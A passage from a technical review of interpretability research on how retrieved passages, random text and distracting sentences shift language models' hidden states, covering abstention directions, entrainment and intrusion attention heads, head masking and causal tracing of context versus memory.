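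Lavi and colleagues instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, and chose the direction that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of that word. The direction could therefore partly represent preparation to write "un". Many of their unhelpful passages were also close in meaning to the question, so they were distracting rather than random.

Stronger evidence that refusal involves more than the first word comes from a model that reasons before it replies. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B, using the hidden states at the last prompt token. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning after this token and refuses only later. Adding the directions in middle layers still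 increased abstention, and the effects across layers were very similar with thinking on or off (correlations of 0.94 for appropriate abstentions and 0.93 for unnecessary ones). These results would be unlikely if the directions only selected the first word of a refusal.

Itai and colleagues also note that Arditi and colleagues (2024), in the original work on refusal directions, excluded late layers to avoid directions that merely reflect output tokens. Yeh and Li's main result comes from the final layer, where this problem is greatest.

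Itai and colleagues found that the directions for different kinds of refusal overlap only slightly, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 between the most effective ones. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also found a shared direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. They describe a process in which the model first commits to refusing, and features in later layers then specify the reason. This is close to what Yeh and Li mean by a refusal mode. Neither Itai's nor Son's study used random retrieved passages, so it is still a guess that such passages trigger the same process.

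### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would make answers and refusals begin with the same word. Researchers could instruct the model to start every reply with "Reply:" and then compare the states at the last prompt token with and without a random passage. If the shift were still large, that would count against the first-word explanation. They should also measure the state just after "Reply:", where the next word would be either "Jimi" or the start of a refusal. If the large shift appeared only there, the first-word explanation would be much more plausible.

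Fixed formats like this already exist. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) restricts the model's output to a set format, whether it answers or abstains. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), all 3,360 outputs begin with the same characters, followed by either an answer or the word "UNKNOWN".

A different experiment would keep the random passage and change the instruction, for instance by telling the model to use its own knowledge when the passage doesn't help. *Positions Are Not Facts* shows how much such wording can matter. Its experiments blocked a model's access to part of the prompt, which could make the model reply "UNKNOWN". The prompt told it to give that reply if it couldn't determine the value. When that sentence was deleted, the model gave the correct label in all 240 cases, even with the block in place. The deletion also shortened the prompt and moved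 later tokens to new positions, so the wording may not explain the whole effect.

If a new instruction removed both the refusals and the large shift, that would mean the shift depends on how the model replies, rather than just on whether the prompt contains unrelated text. But it wouldn't show whether the reply's first word or a refusal mode caused the shift, because removing the refusals would remove both.

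Replies that begin like refusals but then answer the question, such as "The passage does not mention this, but it was Jimi Hendrix," would be more informative. The first-word explanation predicts a large shift for such a reply, while a refusal mode should produce a smaller one because the model isn't refusing. Llama would be a better model to test than Gemma because Llama still answers more than a third of easy TriviaQA questions correctly with a random passage in the prompt.

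## How unrelated text reaches the answer through attention heads

Unrelated text can reach the last prompt token only through attention heads. To find the heads involved, researchers mostly use short prompts with a one-word answer, such as "The capital of Germany is", and put a sentence like "Computers are useful" in front. They measure how the added sentence changes the logits of "Berlin" and other words.

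The sentence could make "Berlin" less likely by raising the logits of other words or by lowering the logit of "Berlin" itself. Researchers have studied the first effect more, but it seems to explain only part of the drop in probability.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues found that language models give higher logits to tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt, even when those tokens are unrelated to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on facts such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit, and compared the logits with and without extra text before the question.

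Even a single random word placed before a question can make a model more likely to answer with that word. For example, a model asked about the colour of a mango's flesh becomes more likely to answer "Promotion" if that word comes before the question. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%. Adding them to the prompt can multiply that probability by 10 to 100, but most remain unlikely answers.

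Interpretability researchers already knew of a related kind of copying by attention heads called induction heads. If a prompt contains a token A followed by B, and A then appears again, these heads raise the logit of B. Unlike entrainment, they need the second A as a cue.

Unrelated sentences and random words also slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Niu and colleagues noted this drop but didn't look for its cause.

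### Searching for the heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues gave each head a switch that could set its output to zero, and trained the switches by gradient descent while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training minimized

logit(distracting token) − logit(correct token) + λ · (share of heads switched off)

where λ sets the cost of switching off more heads. For questions about capitals, the search chose 36 heads. The table gives averages for test questions that the search had not used.

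| | No added text | Added text | Added text, 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Difference | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed the distracting token's gain and left the correct answer further ahead than it had been without any added text. This is unsurprising, because the search rewarded a wide gap rather than a return to the original one. The correct answer ranked first in every condition, so the added text reduced the model's preference for it without changing the reply.

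Without these heads, the model could still do arithmetic, correct spelling and translate, and its accuracy fell by at most about 3%. Niu and colleagues repeated the search for each of 15 types of fact and found a different set of 30 to 110 heads each time. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the type of fact.

### Heads shared across types of fact

Searches for the heads used with different types of fact can return different heads even if the model uses many of the same ones for all of them, because each search may pick a different subset of a shared pool. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this with 19 types of fact, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts put a true statement about another subject before the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They ran a separate search for each type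 of fact and one search over a mixture, and kept the 80 highest-ranked heads from each.

Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate sets. To compare the sets, Zheng and Shi measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead each one restored:

R = (M_off − M_with) / (M_without − M_with)

M is the correct answer's logit minus the distracting token's. The subscripts stand for the prompt with the added statement and the heads turned off, the same prompt with all heads on, and the question alone. An R of 1 means full recovery. R was 1.464 for the mixed set, averaged 1.404 for the separate sets, and was 0.082 for heads that the separate searches rarely chose.

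These results count against Niu and colleagues' conclusion, although each set of heads still worked best on the type of fact used to find it. The effect also depends on many heads, since the top 20 from the mixed search scored only 0.207. Zheng and Shi included only the prompts, about three-quarters of the total, where the added statement had cut the lead by at least 0.5, so the scores don't cover prompts that barely distracted the model.

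### Copying whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied whole sentences instead of single tokens. For example, they put "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, and measured how much more likely the model became to reply with the sentence about Paris. They found this increase in 26 models from seven families.

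In the six models Liu and Chu examined more closely, the average log-probability per token of the copied sentence rose by 2.02, making each token about 7.5 times as likely on average. They searched for relevant heads separately for each type of fact, and switching off the heads found for that type reduced the rise to 0.05. They also tested a shared set of the heads found in at least half of these searches. Switching off this set, which contained 2–4% of each model's heads, reduced the rise to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

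Accuracy recovered much less. The six models answered 77.5% of questions correctly without an added sentence and 60.7% with one. Switching off the heads chosen for each type of fact nearly eliminated the copying but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. Switching off the shared set raised it to 64.5%, recovering under a quarter of the loss. Some of the shortfall comes from switching off heads at all, since doing so for the heads chosen for each type of fact lowered accuracy by 6.8 points even without an added sentence. But adding those points back to the 62.1% would give only about 69%, so copying probably isn't the main reason the models got these questions wrong.

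Liu and Chu's instruction-tuned models lost less accuracy than their base models. Adding a true sentence on the same topic but about a different subject lowered accuracy by 34.7 points in base Llama-3.1-8B and by only 6.2 in the tuned version. Yeh and Li found that random passages did more harm to tuned models, but those models lost most of their accuracy by refusing to answer. One short sentence on the same topic may be less likely to cause a refusal than a 256-word passage about something else.

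### Larger models copy random words more

The effect of model size depends on the kind of text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Including a random word in the prompt raised that word's logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Including a statement that contradicted the correct answer raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest.

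In the fitted power law, E(N) = a · N^b, E is the gain in logits and N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was 0.217 for random words and −0.330 for false statements, so doubling a model's size increases the gain by about 16% for random words and reduces it by about 20% for false statements. The trends had the same directions in Pythia, a second family of models.

With whole sentences, however, Liu and Chu found that larger models copied true ones less but false ones slightly more, so it's not clear that larger models resist false statements in general. The trend for random words may mean that models as large as Yeh and Li's copy more from random passages, but the largest model in the scaling study had only 13 billion parameters. Random words barely changed the correct answer's logit, which rose by 0.10 in the smallest model and fell by 0.21 in the largest.

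### When the correct answer loses support

When the logits of other words rise, "Berlin" becomes less probable even if its own logit stays the same, so entrainment can't explain why the logit of "Berlin" falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues studied this fall in GPT-2 XL and four other base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main example shows how much the fall depends on the text before "The capital of Germany is".

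| Text before the question | Type in the study | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | golden | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | related | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | random | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | irrelevant | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | irrelevant | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | counterfactual | −2.6 |

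The longer sentence about computers does nearly as much harm as the false claim about Munich. If all other logits stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 in the logit for "Berlin" would divide its odds by three, and a rise of 4.8 would multiply them by about 120.

Other logits also change, and the average effects over many facts are smaller than the effect in the example. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short unrelated sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short sentence increased both the logit and the lead. However, unrelated paragraphs of about 100 tokens reduced the lead in all five models, by 0.73 to 1.26. A sentence stating the answer raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.50 to 0.96 on average.

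### What happens to the question and the unrelated words

Kukreja and colleagues found that adding an unrelated sentence barely changed the associations that feed-forward networks add at the subject, even though the subject comes after the sentence and can attend to it. This suggests that the cause is not a disruption of the associations added at "Germany".

The answer still depended on the feed-forward outputs at the subject. Deleting the early outputs lowered the correct logit by 3.1 to 5.5 without an unrelated sentence and by 3.1 to 4.6 with one.

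The networks also add associations at unrelated words such as "Computers", and these associations were about as strong as those at the subject. Attention heads can therefore carry information about either computers or Germany to the last position.

Some attention heads copy words from unrelated text into the answer, and Kukreja and colleagues call these parroting heads. To test the copying, they replaced one word's value vector with another word's while keeping all the attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the new word. The heads could also copy from several words at once, in proportion to the attention each received.

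Most of this copying still depended on a repeated token that an induction head would use. When the researchers removed that token, the parroting heads kept only 7–26% of their effect on the copied word. Blocking eight of these heads from attending to an unrelated sentence changed the correct answer's logit by only −0.01 to +0.11 in the five models. This fits Liu and Chu's finding that removing nearly all the copying restored little accuracy.

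Another group of heads, in the middle layers, finds answers in the text. When the text contained the answer, these heads gave it 19–27% of their attention. They gave unrelated filler only about 1%.

### Restoring the middle layers

Even so, much of the damage builds up in the middle of the model. Kukreja and colleagues located it with activation patching, which copies values from a run on the question alone into a run with the added text. If the correct answer recovers, the difference between the original and copied values must have contributed to the damage.

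The researchers replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position only. In four of the five models, this reversed 41–90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit. The fifth, Qwen, showed no clear recovery from unrelated paragraphs.

Blocking these heads' attention to the unrelated text raised the logit by at most 0.17. Most of the change in their outputs must therefore come from somewhere else, such as changes that earlier layers have already made to the last token's state. Replacing the outputs isn't a practical defence either, because in the same four models it removed 45–87% of the benefit from a sentence that stated the answer.

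### Intrusion heads

To find a smaller set of heads, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head on two things: how much attention it gave to the unrelated text, and how much less it supported the correct answer than it did without that text. A head's direct support for a token is the dot product of the head's output and the token's unembedding vector. The intrusion score is

s(h) = (1/N) Σ a_h · max(0, support_without − support_with)

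where N is the number of test prompts and a_h is the share of the head's attention, at the last position, that goes to the unrelated text. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to "Computers are useful", and its support for "Berlin" falls from 2.0 to 1.2. That prompt adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the sum. A head that attends to the sentence without losing support for the answer adds nothing, and neither does one that loses support without attending to the sentence.

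The highest-scoring heads are called intrusion heads. They are mostly in the last third of the layers, except in GPT-2 XL. A short unrelated sentence drew an extra 9–25% of their attention. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, some of this attention shifted away from the words that specify the requested fact, such as "capital". In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it shifted away from the special token at the start of the prompt, so these heads still attended to the question about as much as before.

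Kukreja and colleagues then split each head's output into two parts:

o_h = P_h + U_h

P_h is the contribution from the unrelated text, and U_h is the contribution from all other positions, including the question. In every model except Mistral, most of the extra support for words in the unrelated text came from P_h. P_h had almost no effect on the correct answer. The correct answer lost support because of U_h.

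So the heads' support for "Berlin" weakens, rather than the heads picking up something from "Computers" that counts directly against it. This can happen because a head's attention weights must add up to one. If 20% of the weight moves to the unrelated text and the rest keeps its proportions, the question's contribution shrinks by a fifth. However, shifting attention can't be the whole explanation, because the largest loss in Llama, Mistral and Qwen came from the last position itself, whose state earlier layers had already changed.

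Much of the loss may not depend on the text's content. When Kukreja and colleagues compared unrelated text with neutral filler of the same length, the extra support for the text's own words remained, but much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared. Length could therefore explain some of the shift that Yeh and Li measured against prompts with no passage, but not the difference between random and relevant passages.

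Patching gives a better idea of how much these heads matter. Replacing the outputs of the top 20 intrusion heads with their outputs on the question alone restored part of the logit lost when a short sentence was added: 24% in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with 20 random heads restored less than 5% in each model.

The intrusion heads seem to attend to the unrelated text directly, rather than in response to the words that parroting heads copy to the last position. When Kukreja and colleagues removed the copied material from the vectors that direct the intrusion heads' attention, that attention hardly changed, and neither did the probability of the correct answer.

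The intrusion heads may also be different from the entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. The two sets also have no heads in common, but this is weaker evidence because two random selections of the same sizes would have no overlap about half the time.

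### Replacing the state and masking the heads

Kukreja and colleagues tested two remedies on longer tasks in the four larger base models. The first is the last-token replacement described earlier, repeated for every word the model generates. The second, called masking, stops selected heads from attending to the context when they write to the last position. If the unrelated text receives a share a_h of a head's attention, blocking it redistributes that share over the remaining positions and changes the head's output by

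−P_h + (a_h / (1 − a_h)) · U_h

Masking therefore removes the unrelated text's contribution and strengthens the question's. If a_h is 0.2 and the head's inputs stay the same, the question's contribution grows by 25%.

The next table gives the share of lost accuracy that each remedy recovered.

| Task | Added material | State replaced | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
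| GSM-DC | irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC | an irrelevant sentence in arithmetic problems | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA | irrelevant medical abstracts | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Average | | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

On GSM-IC, Mistral's accuracy fell from 66% to 38% when an irrelevant sentence appeared in the problem. Replacing the state restored accuracy to 66%, and masking ten heads raised it to 51%. On HotpotQA, eight extra paragraphs reduced Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking ten heads raised it to 47%.

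The near-complete recovery from replacing the state is less impressive than it looks, because the replacement happens just before the last few layers, when the model has mostly chosen the next word. The method also requires running the model on a prompt without the distracting material, and anyone who could produce that prompt could simply use the model's answer to it.

Masking doesn't need the second prompt, and the same ten heads can be used for different tasks. When the researchers repeated the search on each task, at least nine of the ten heads were the same. But a user still has to specify which part of the prompt is context, and the mask doesn't distinguish useful from useless context.

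Masking 20 heads may do worse than masking ten because the larger set includes some heads that also retrieve answers from the context. The set of 20 is the top of the intrusion ranking, while the set of ten excludes these dual-use heads. In HotpotQA and PubMedQA, the prompt contains both distracting passages and the supporting passages the model needs to answer, so masking dual-use heads removes some of the evidence along with some of the distraction. In a separate test where the context stated the answer, masking retrieval heads did much more harm than masking intrusion heads.

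The mechanism that Kukreja and colleagues traced in short factual prompts is a plausible but incomplete explanation of why masking attention heads helps on longer tasks, and it may not be the main reason. On the factual prompts, unrelated text lowered Llama's logit for the correct answer by more than 1.4. Masking ten heads raised it by only about 0.01, while masking 20 raised it by about 0.15 and also did better when the context stated the answer. Judged by these logits, 20 heads should be the better choice, and masking ten should barely help. Yet masking ten heads recovered 71% of the accuracy Llama had lost on GSM-IC.

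The averages also hide some weak results. The GSM-IC figures for masking come from only two models. On PubMedQA, the recovery from masking ten heads falls from 63.3% to 45.3% when the calculation includes only the conditions in which the researchers tested all three interventions. Adding one extra abstract raised Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA from 62% to 66%, and masking lowered it to 57%.

### Why base models show no visible shift

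Kukreja and colleagues found that unrelated text weakens the correct answer in base models, but Yeh and Li's plots show almost no shift in base models given random passages. The two results are compatible, because a small turn in the final state can noticeably lower one logit. The argument that limited the cosine for a change of first word also applies to a single token. If its unembedding vector w has length ‖w‖ and its logit falls by D, then

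cos(h, h′) ≤ 1 − D² / (2 ‖w‖²)

With a vector of length 20, a turn of only about 3 degrees (a cosine of 0.998) can produce a drop of 1.1. The real turn may be larger, but a drop like the one for "Berlin" doesn't require a large shift. The confident switch from an answer to a refusal in the previous section's example needed a turn of at least 41 degrees.

The state may also turn in a different direction for each question, slightly away from "Berlin" for one and slightly away from "Hendrix" for another. Such turns wouldn't form a separate group on a two-dimensional plot, even if every one of them weakened the correct answer.

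A small drop in the correct answer's logit also doesn't necessarily change the reply, because an answer with a large lead can still rank first. This could explain why base Gemma's accuracy on easy TriviaQA questions was only 3 points lower with a random passage than with a relevant one. Measuring the correct answer's logit in base Gemma with and without a random passage would help test this explanation.

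It's less clear whether intrusion heads contribute to refusals in tuned models. Kukreja and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found that about six of the ten heads selected for masking were the same. But they gave both models plain text to continue, without the chat format that tuned models normally receive. A weaker answer might make a refusal more likely, but testing that would require prompts that the model refuses. Their study also used distractors chosen and placed by the researchers, and it included no mixture-of-experts models such as Yeh and Li's Llama and Qwen.

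## Why relevant passages cause only small shifts

Relevant passages are the most likely to improve an answer, but they move the final state much less than random passages do. Relevant passages had their largest effect on all three models on PopQA, but even there the average probe distances were only 0.53 for Llama and 0.31 for Qwen, compared with 0.75 and 0.66 for random passages. In Yeh and Li's plots, the states for relevant passages stay near the no-passage states for both easy and hard questions.

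Yeh and Li explain the small shift differently for easy and hard questions. On easy questions, they argue, the passage confirms what the model learned in training, so it causes little shift in the hidden state. On hard questions the model has little knowledge for the passage to confirm, and they conclude that the passage often gives too weak a signal to change the state much. They connect this with their observation that the states with and without a relevant passage become more similar in the later layers.

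The small shift alone doesn't establish either explanation. Yeh and Li tested the first with a separate measurement, and their accuracy figures are relevant to the second.

### Testing the confirmation explanation

A passage that confirms an answer and a passage the model ignores would both leave the final state almost unchanged. To tell them apart, Yeh and Li looked at how confident the models were in their replies. They took the questions a model answered correctly both alone and with a relevant passage, and computed the length-normalized log-likelihood of each reply:

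s = (1/T) Σ log P(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply and y_t is the token at position t. The score is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens it produced, so a score closer to zero means more confidence. If the passage confirms the answer, the score should be higher with the passage than without it.

Yeh and Li used a paired t-test to compare the two scores, testing only for an increase. The t-statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and a negative value means the score fell on average when the model had the passage.

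| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.12 | −1.79 | −1.27 | 14.38 |
| Llama4-17B | 5.36 | −2.85 | 2.14 | 8.45 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.53 | 0.97 | −0.66 | 12.22 |

The increase is significant in seven of the 12 pairs of model and dataset, none of them on NQ. The weakest of the seven is Llama's result on PopQA, which Yeh and Li mark as significant at the 1% level. Its t of 2.14 is significant only at about the 2% level, and it wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for running 12 tests. The score fell in four pairs, and Llama's fell far enough on NQ that a test for a decrease would have been significant.

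There is good support for higher confidence on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but very little on the other two datasets. A higher score also may not mean more confidence in the answer itself, because the two scores for a question may come from replies with different wording. For example, a model that replies "Jimi Hendrix" with a probability of 0.6 for "Jimi" and 0.98 for "Hendrix" gets a score of −0.27. If a passage leads the model to add four more words that repeat the question, each with a probability of 0.98, the score rises to −0.10 even though "Jimi" is no more probable than before. Copying phrases from the passage would raise the score in a similar way. Scoring the same fixed answer in both conditions would avoid this problem.

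The test also leaves out every question where the model's correct answer changed to something else once it had the passage, so "confirmation" describes only the questions it still answered correctly. With a relevant passage, the tuned models answered 73 to 95% of their easy questions correctly. On NQ, Gemma got 15.5% of its easy questions wrong and abstained on another 4.7%. If the models sampled their replies, some of this loss would have happened on asking again without the passage, because a question counts as easy after one correct reply.

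### Accuracy on hard questions

By definition, a model answers none of its hard questions correctly without a retrieved passage. With a relevant passage, the tuned models answered 35 to 81% of them correctly, which is hard to reconcile with Yeh and Li's conclusion that retrieval has a limited impact on these questions.

A model might also answer some hard questions correctly on a second attempt. Giving base models a random passage roughly tests this, because they mostly keep answering and the passage doesn't help them. The table shows the percentage of hard questions answered correctly.

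| Model and dataset | Tuned, relevant | Base, relevant | Base, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 65.2 | 52.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma, NQ | 62.1 | 43.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 70.5 | 76.7 | 9.7 |
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 44.3 | 44.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 62.8 | 67.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama, NQ | 64.0 | 58.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama, PopQA | 79.8 | 79.6 | 20.8 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 35.3 | 34.1 | 20.8 |
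| Qwen, TriviaQA | 64.5 | – | – |
| Qwen, NQ | 66.7 | – | – |
| Qwen, PopQA | 81.0 | – | – |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 44.0 | – | – |

On datasets other than StrategyQA, base models did 33 to 67 percentage points better with a relevant passage than with a random one, a difference too large to be due to chance.

StrategyQA is different because its questions are yes-or-no, so a model that changes a wrong answer always ends up with the right one. A model that answered at random after seeing the passage would get half of its hard questions right, which is more than any of the three models did. The base models scored 13 to 21 points higher with relevant passages than with random ones, so the passages may have helped a little. But a relevant passage might also just make a model change its answer more often.

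These percentages cover only questions for which the search found at least one relevant passage, so they overstate how much retrieval helps with hard questions overall. But some of the remaining errors may occur because the relevant passage supplies only one step of the reasoning, not because the model failed to use it.

### How a small shift can change an answer

As the section on random passages explained, a small turn can change the first word of a reply if the original word's logit was only slightly above the next candidate's. A model that doesn't know an answer will often have several candidates with similar logits, so a small turn may be enough. This isn't always true, because models can be confidently wrong. The right and wrong replies may also begin with the same word and differ only at a later position, which Yeh and Li didn't measure.

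The size of the shift is therefore a poor measure of a passage's influence. On TriviaQA, relevant passages moved Gemma's final state much less than random ones, yet they raised its accuracy on hard questions from zero to 65.2%, while random passages left it at zero.

### More wrong answers than with distracting passages

One result seems to support the view that models struggle to use relevant passages. On hard TriviaQA questions, tuned Gemma gave wrong answers 27.8% of the time with a relevant passage and 25.1% with a distracting one. Wrong answers were also more common with relevant passages on StrategyQA for both Gemma and Llama, but not in the other five comparisons. Yeh and Li suggest that the relevant passage may compete with the model's own weak knowledge without either prevailing.

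Abstentions provide a simpler explanation. With a distracting passage, Gemma declined to answer 74.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions, so it had far fewer chances to be wrong. With a relevant passage, it declined only 7.0%. It correctly answered 70% of the questions it attempted with a relevant passage and under 3% of those it attempted with a distracting one.

The base models abstain much less and don't show the odd pattern. On hard TriviaQA questions, base Gemma answers wrongly 35.6% of the time with a relevant passage and 72.4% of the time with a distracting one. Relevant passages led to fewer wrong answers in all eight comparisons for base models. The model's memory and the passage may still compete to some extent, but these error rates aren't evidence that they do.

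### Tracing the answer to its source

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Yeh and Li's. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, they found that models given a relevant passage rely heavily on it and make little use of what they learned in training. They tested Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) on 1,209 facts of the kind language models usually know. For example, the models had to complete "Eavan Boland was born in" with "Dublin". GPT-4 wrote a short context for each fact, in five segments of about 20 words, and the answer appeared exactly once.

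Their main method, causal tracing, estimates how much one part of a model contributes to an answer. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for some of the words, such as "Eavan Boland", which makes "Dublin" less probable.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one of the saved values.

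The indirect effect of that value is the probability it recovers:

IE = P_restored(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)

For example, if noise reduces the probability of "Dublin" to 0.1 and restoring one value raises it to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.2. Wadhwa and colleagues focused on the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the question's subject, where earlier research found that models retrieve facts from their weights. Across 50 prompts in Llama-2, the average indirect effect was 0.2 without a context and 0.0375 with one.

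That comparison is flawed because the researchers corrupted only the subject when there was no context, but corrupted both the subject and the entire context when there was one. Restoring the subject then leaves about 100 words of noise in the prompt, which might keep the probability of "Dublin" low even if the model were still using its memory. The size of the drop is also uncertain. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short follow-up by an overlapping team, reported a drop of about 10 times in Llama-2 and 35 times in Phi-2.

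In a second experiment, which didn't use noise, Wadhwa and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the question. Without a context, this lowered the probability of the answer by 95% in Llama-2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2. With a context, the drop was under 5% in both. This is the best evidence that the models get from the context much of the information they would otherwise get from the subject.

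Memory may still contribute appreciably to the answer. The context about Eavan Boland begins by saying that she was born in Dublin. The experiment blocked attention to the answer word in the context but not to that mention of her name, where the model could retrieve the fact from its weights. The block lowered the answer's probability by only 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2, so most of the support for the answer must have been able to reach the last token by another route. The prompt also told the models to use the context "and not prior knowledge", so some of their reliance on the passage may come from following that instruction, although Wadhwa and colleagues leave instruction-tuned models to future work.

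### Whether the findings conflict

Wadhwa and colleagues measured where the answer comes from, while Yeh and Li measured how much the final state changes. On easy questions, both results can be true. Suppose that without a passage, feed-forward networks at the subject contribute 10 units of support for "Dublin" to the final state. With a passage, they contribute 2, and attention heads that read the answer from the text contribute 8. The total is still 10, so the state hasn't moved along the direction that supports "Dublin", even though most of the support now comes from the attention heads.

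Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, describe the same difficulty for a model's output when passage and memory agree. The toy example extends the problem to the final hidden state. Confirmation and complete reliance on the passage both predict a small shift, so Yeh and Li's measurements don't contradict Wadhwa and colleagues. But the measurements also provide little basis for Yeh and Li's claim that the passage mainly reinforces existing knowledge.

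Yu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the shift differs by source. In nine model variants, they compared last-token states with and without a document, using Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and passages from after February 2018. A classifier using the direction of the shift at several layers separated the two groups fairly well, scoring from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The size of the shift worked nearly as well on average. But when they matched the passages by topic, the size-based score for Mistral-7B fell from 0.929 to 0.580, while the direction-based score held up.

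This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting the size of a shift. The result is less informative about memory, because models released in 2024 had probably seen much of Wikipedia from after 2018 too. Yu and colleagues also stress that their method can't identify the source of an individual reply.

### Tests on newer models

Later experiments support Wadhwa and colleagues' view that models can answer from a passage by a fairly direct route. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. They made the models answer from the context by replacing the true answer there with a plausible alternative, such as New York for the location of the Space Needle. They made the models answer from memory by replacing the answer in the context with a punctuation mark.

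They then copied values from a run on unrelated text into the normal run, and counted a component as important if this destroyed the answer. Replacing the values of about ten attention heads was enough to disrupt answers from the context. Disrupting answers from memory took more than 30 heads, and feed-forward networks mattered more consistently for these answers. There was little overlap between the components that mattered for each kind of answer.

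Because every test prompt ruled out one of the sources, this result doesn't show which group the model relies on when passage and memory agree. Basu and colleagues also found that the heads that locate an answer in the context still attended to it when the model answered from memory, so attention to an answer is weak evidence that the model used it.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tests this on more recent models, Qwen3.5-2B and 9B. Jumle measured how a fact such as "My dog's name is Pepper" shifted the hidden states in late layers, averaged the shift over some follow-up messages, and added it to the hidden states in a new conversation without the fact. If the shift carried the fact's influence, the models should have been able to use the fact. They did so cleanly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the fact was in the prompt. When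 the shift was added at higher strengths, they often just repeated "Pepper".

Jumle's explanation is that attention returns to the stated fact at each new position and extracts what the question needs, which a fixed vector can't do. The same would apply to a retrieved passage, which would keep influencing the reply beyond its effect on the last prompt token. In a separate test, Jumle found that models took the answer from the place where the prompt stated it, and that the subject's position held no copy. But the facts in this study were new to the models, so they couldn't have answered from memory. The stored shift was also an average over several messages, so it was cruder than the shift Yeh and Li measured.

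The strongest support for Yeh and Li's reading comes from *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025). The researchers instructed Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to follow only the context, only their memory, or both. They then learned two directions at right angles, one for each source, and measured how strongly the hidden state at the answer aligned with each. The state aligned more with the memory direction when the context supported the model's own answer, and more with the context direction when the two conflicted.

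In this comparison, the type of context varies with the type of question. Most of the conflicting contexts came from the Fakepedia datasets, which attach false statements to simple facts. The supporting contexts came mainly from StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, which test reasoning and common sense. A passage for such a question often supplies only part of what the model needs, so the model must rely on memory for the rest. The contexts used by Wadhwa and colleagues, by contrast, stated the answer explicitly.

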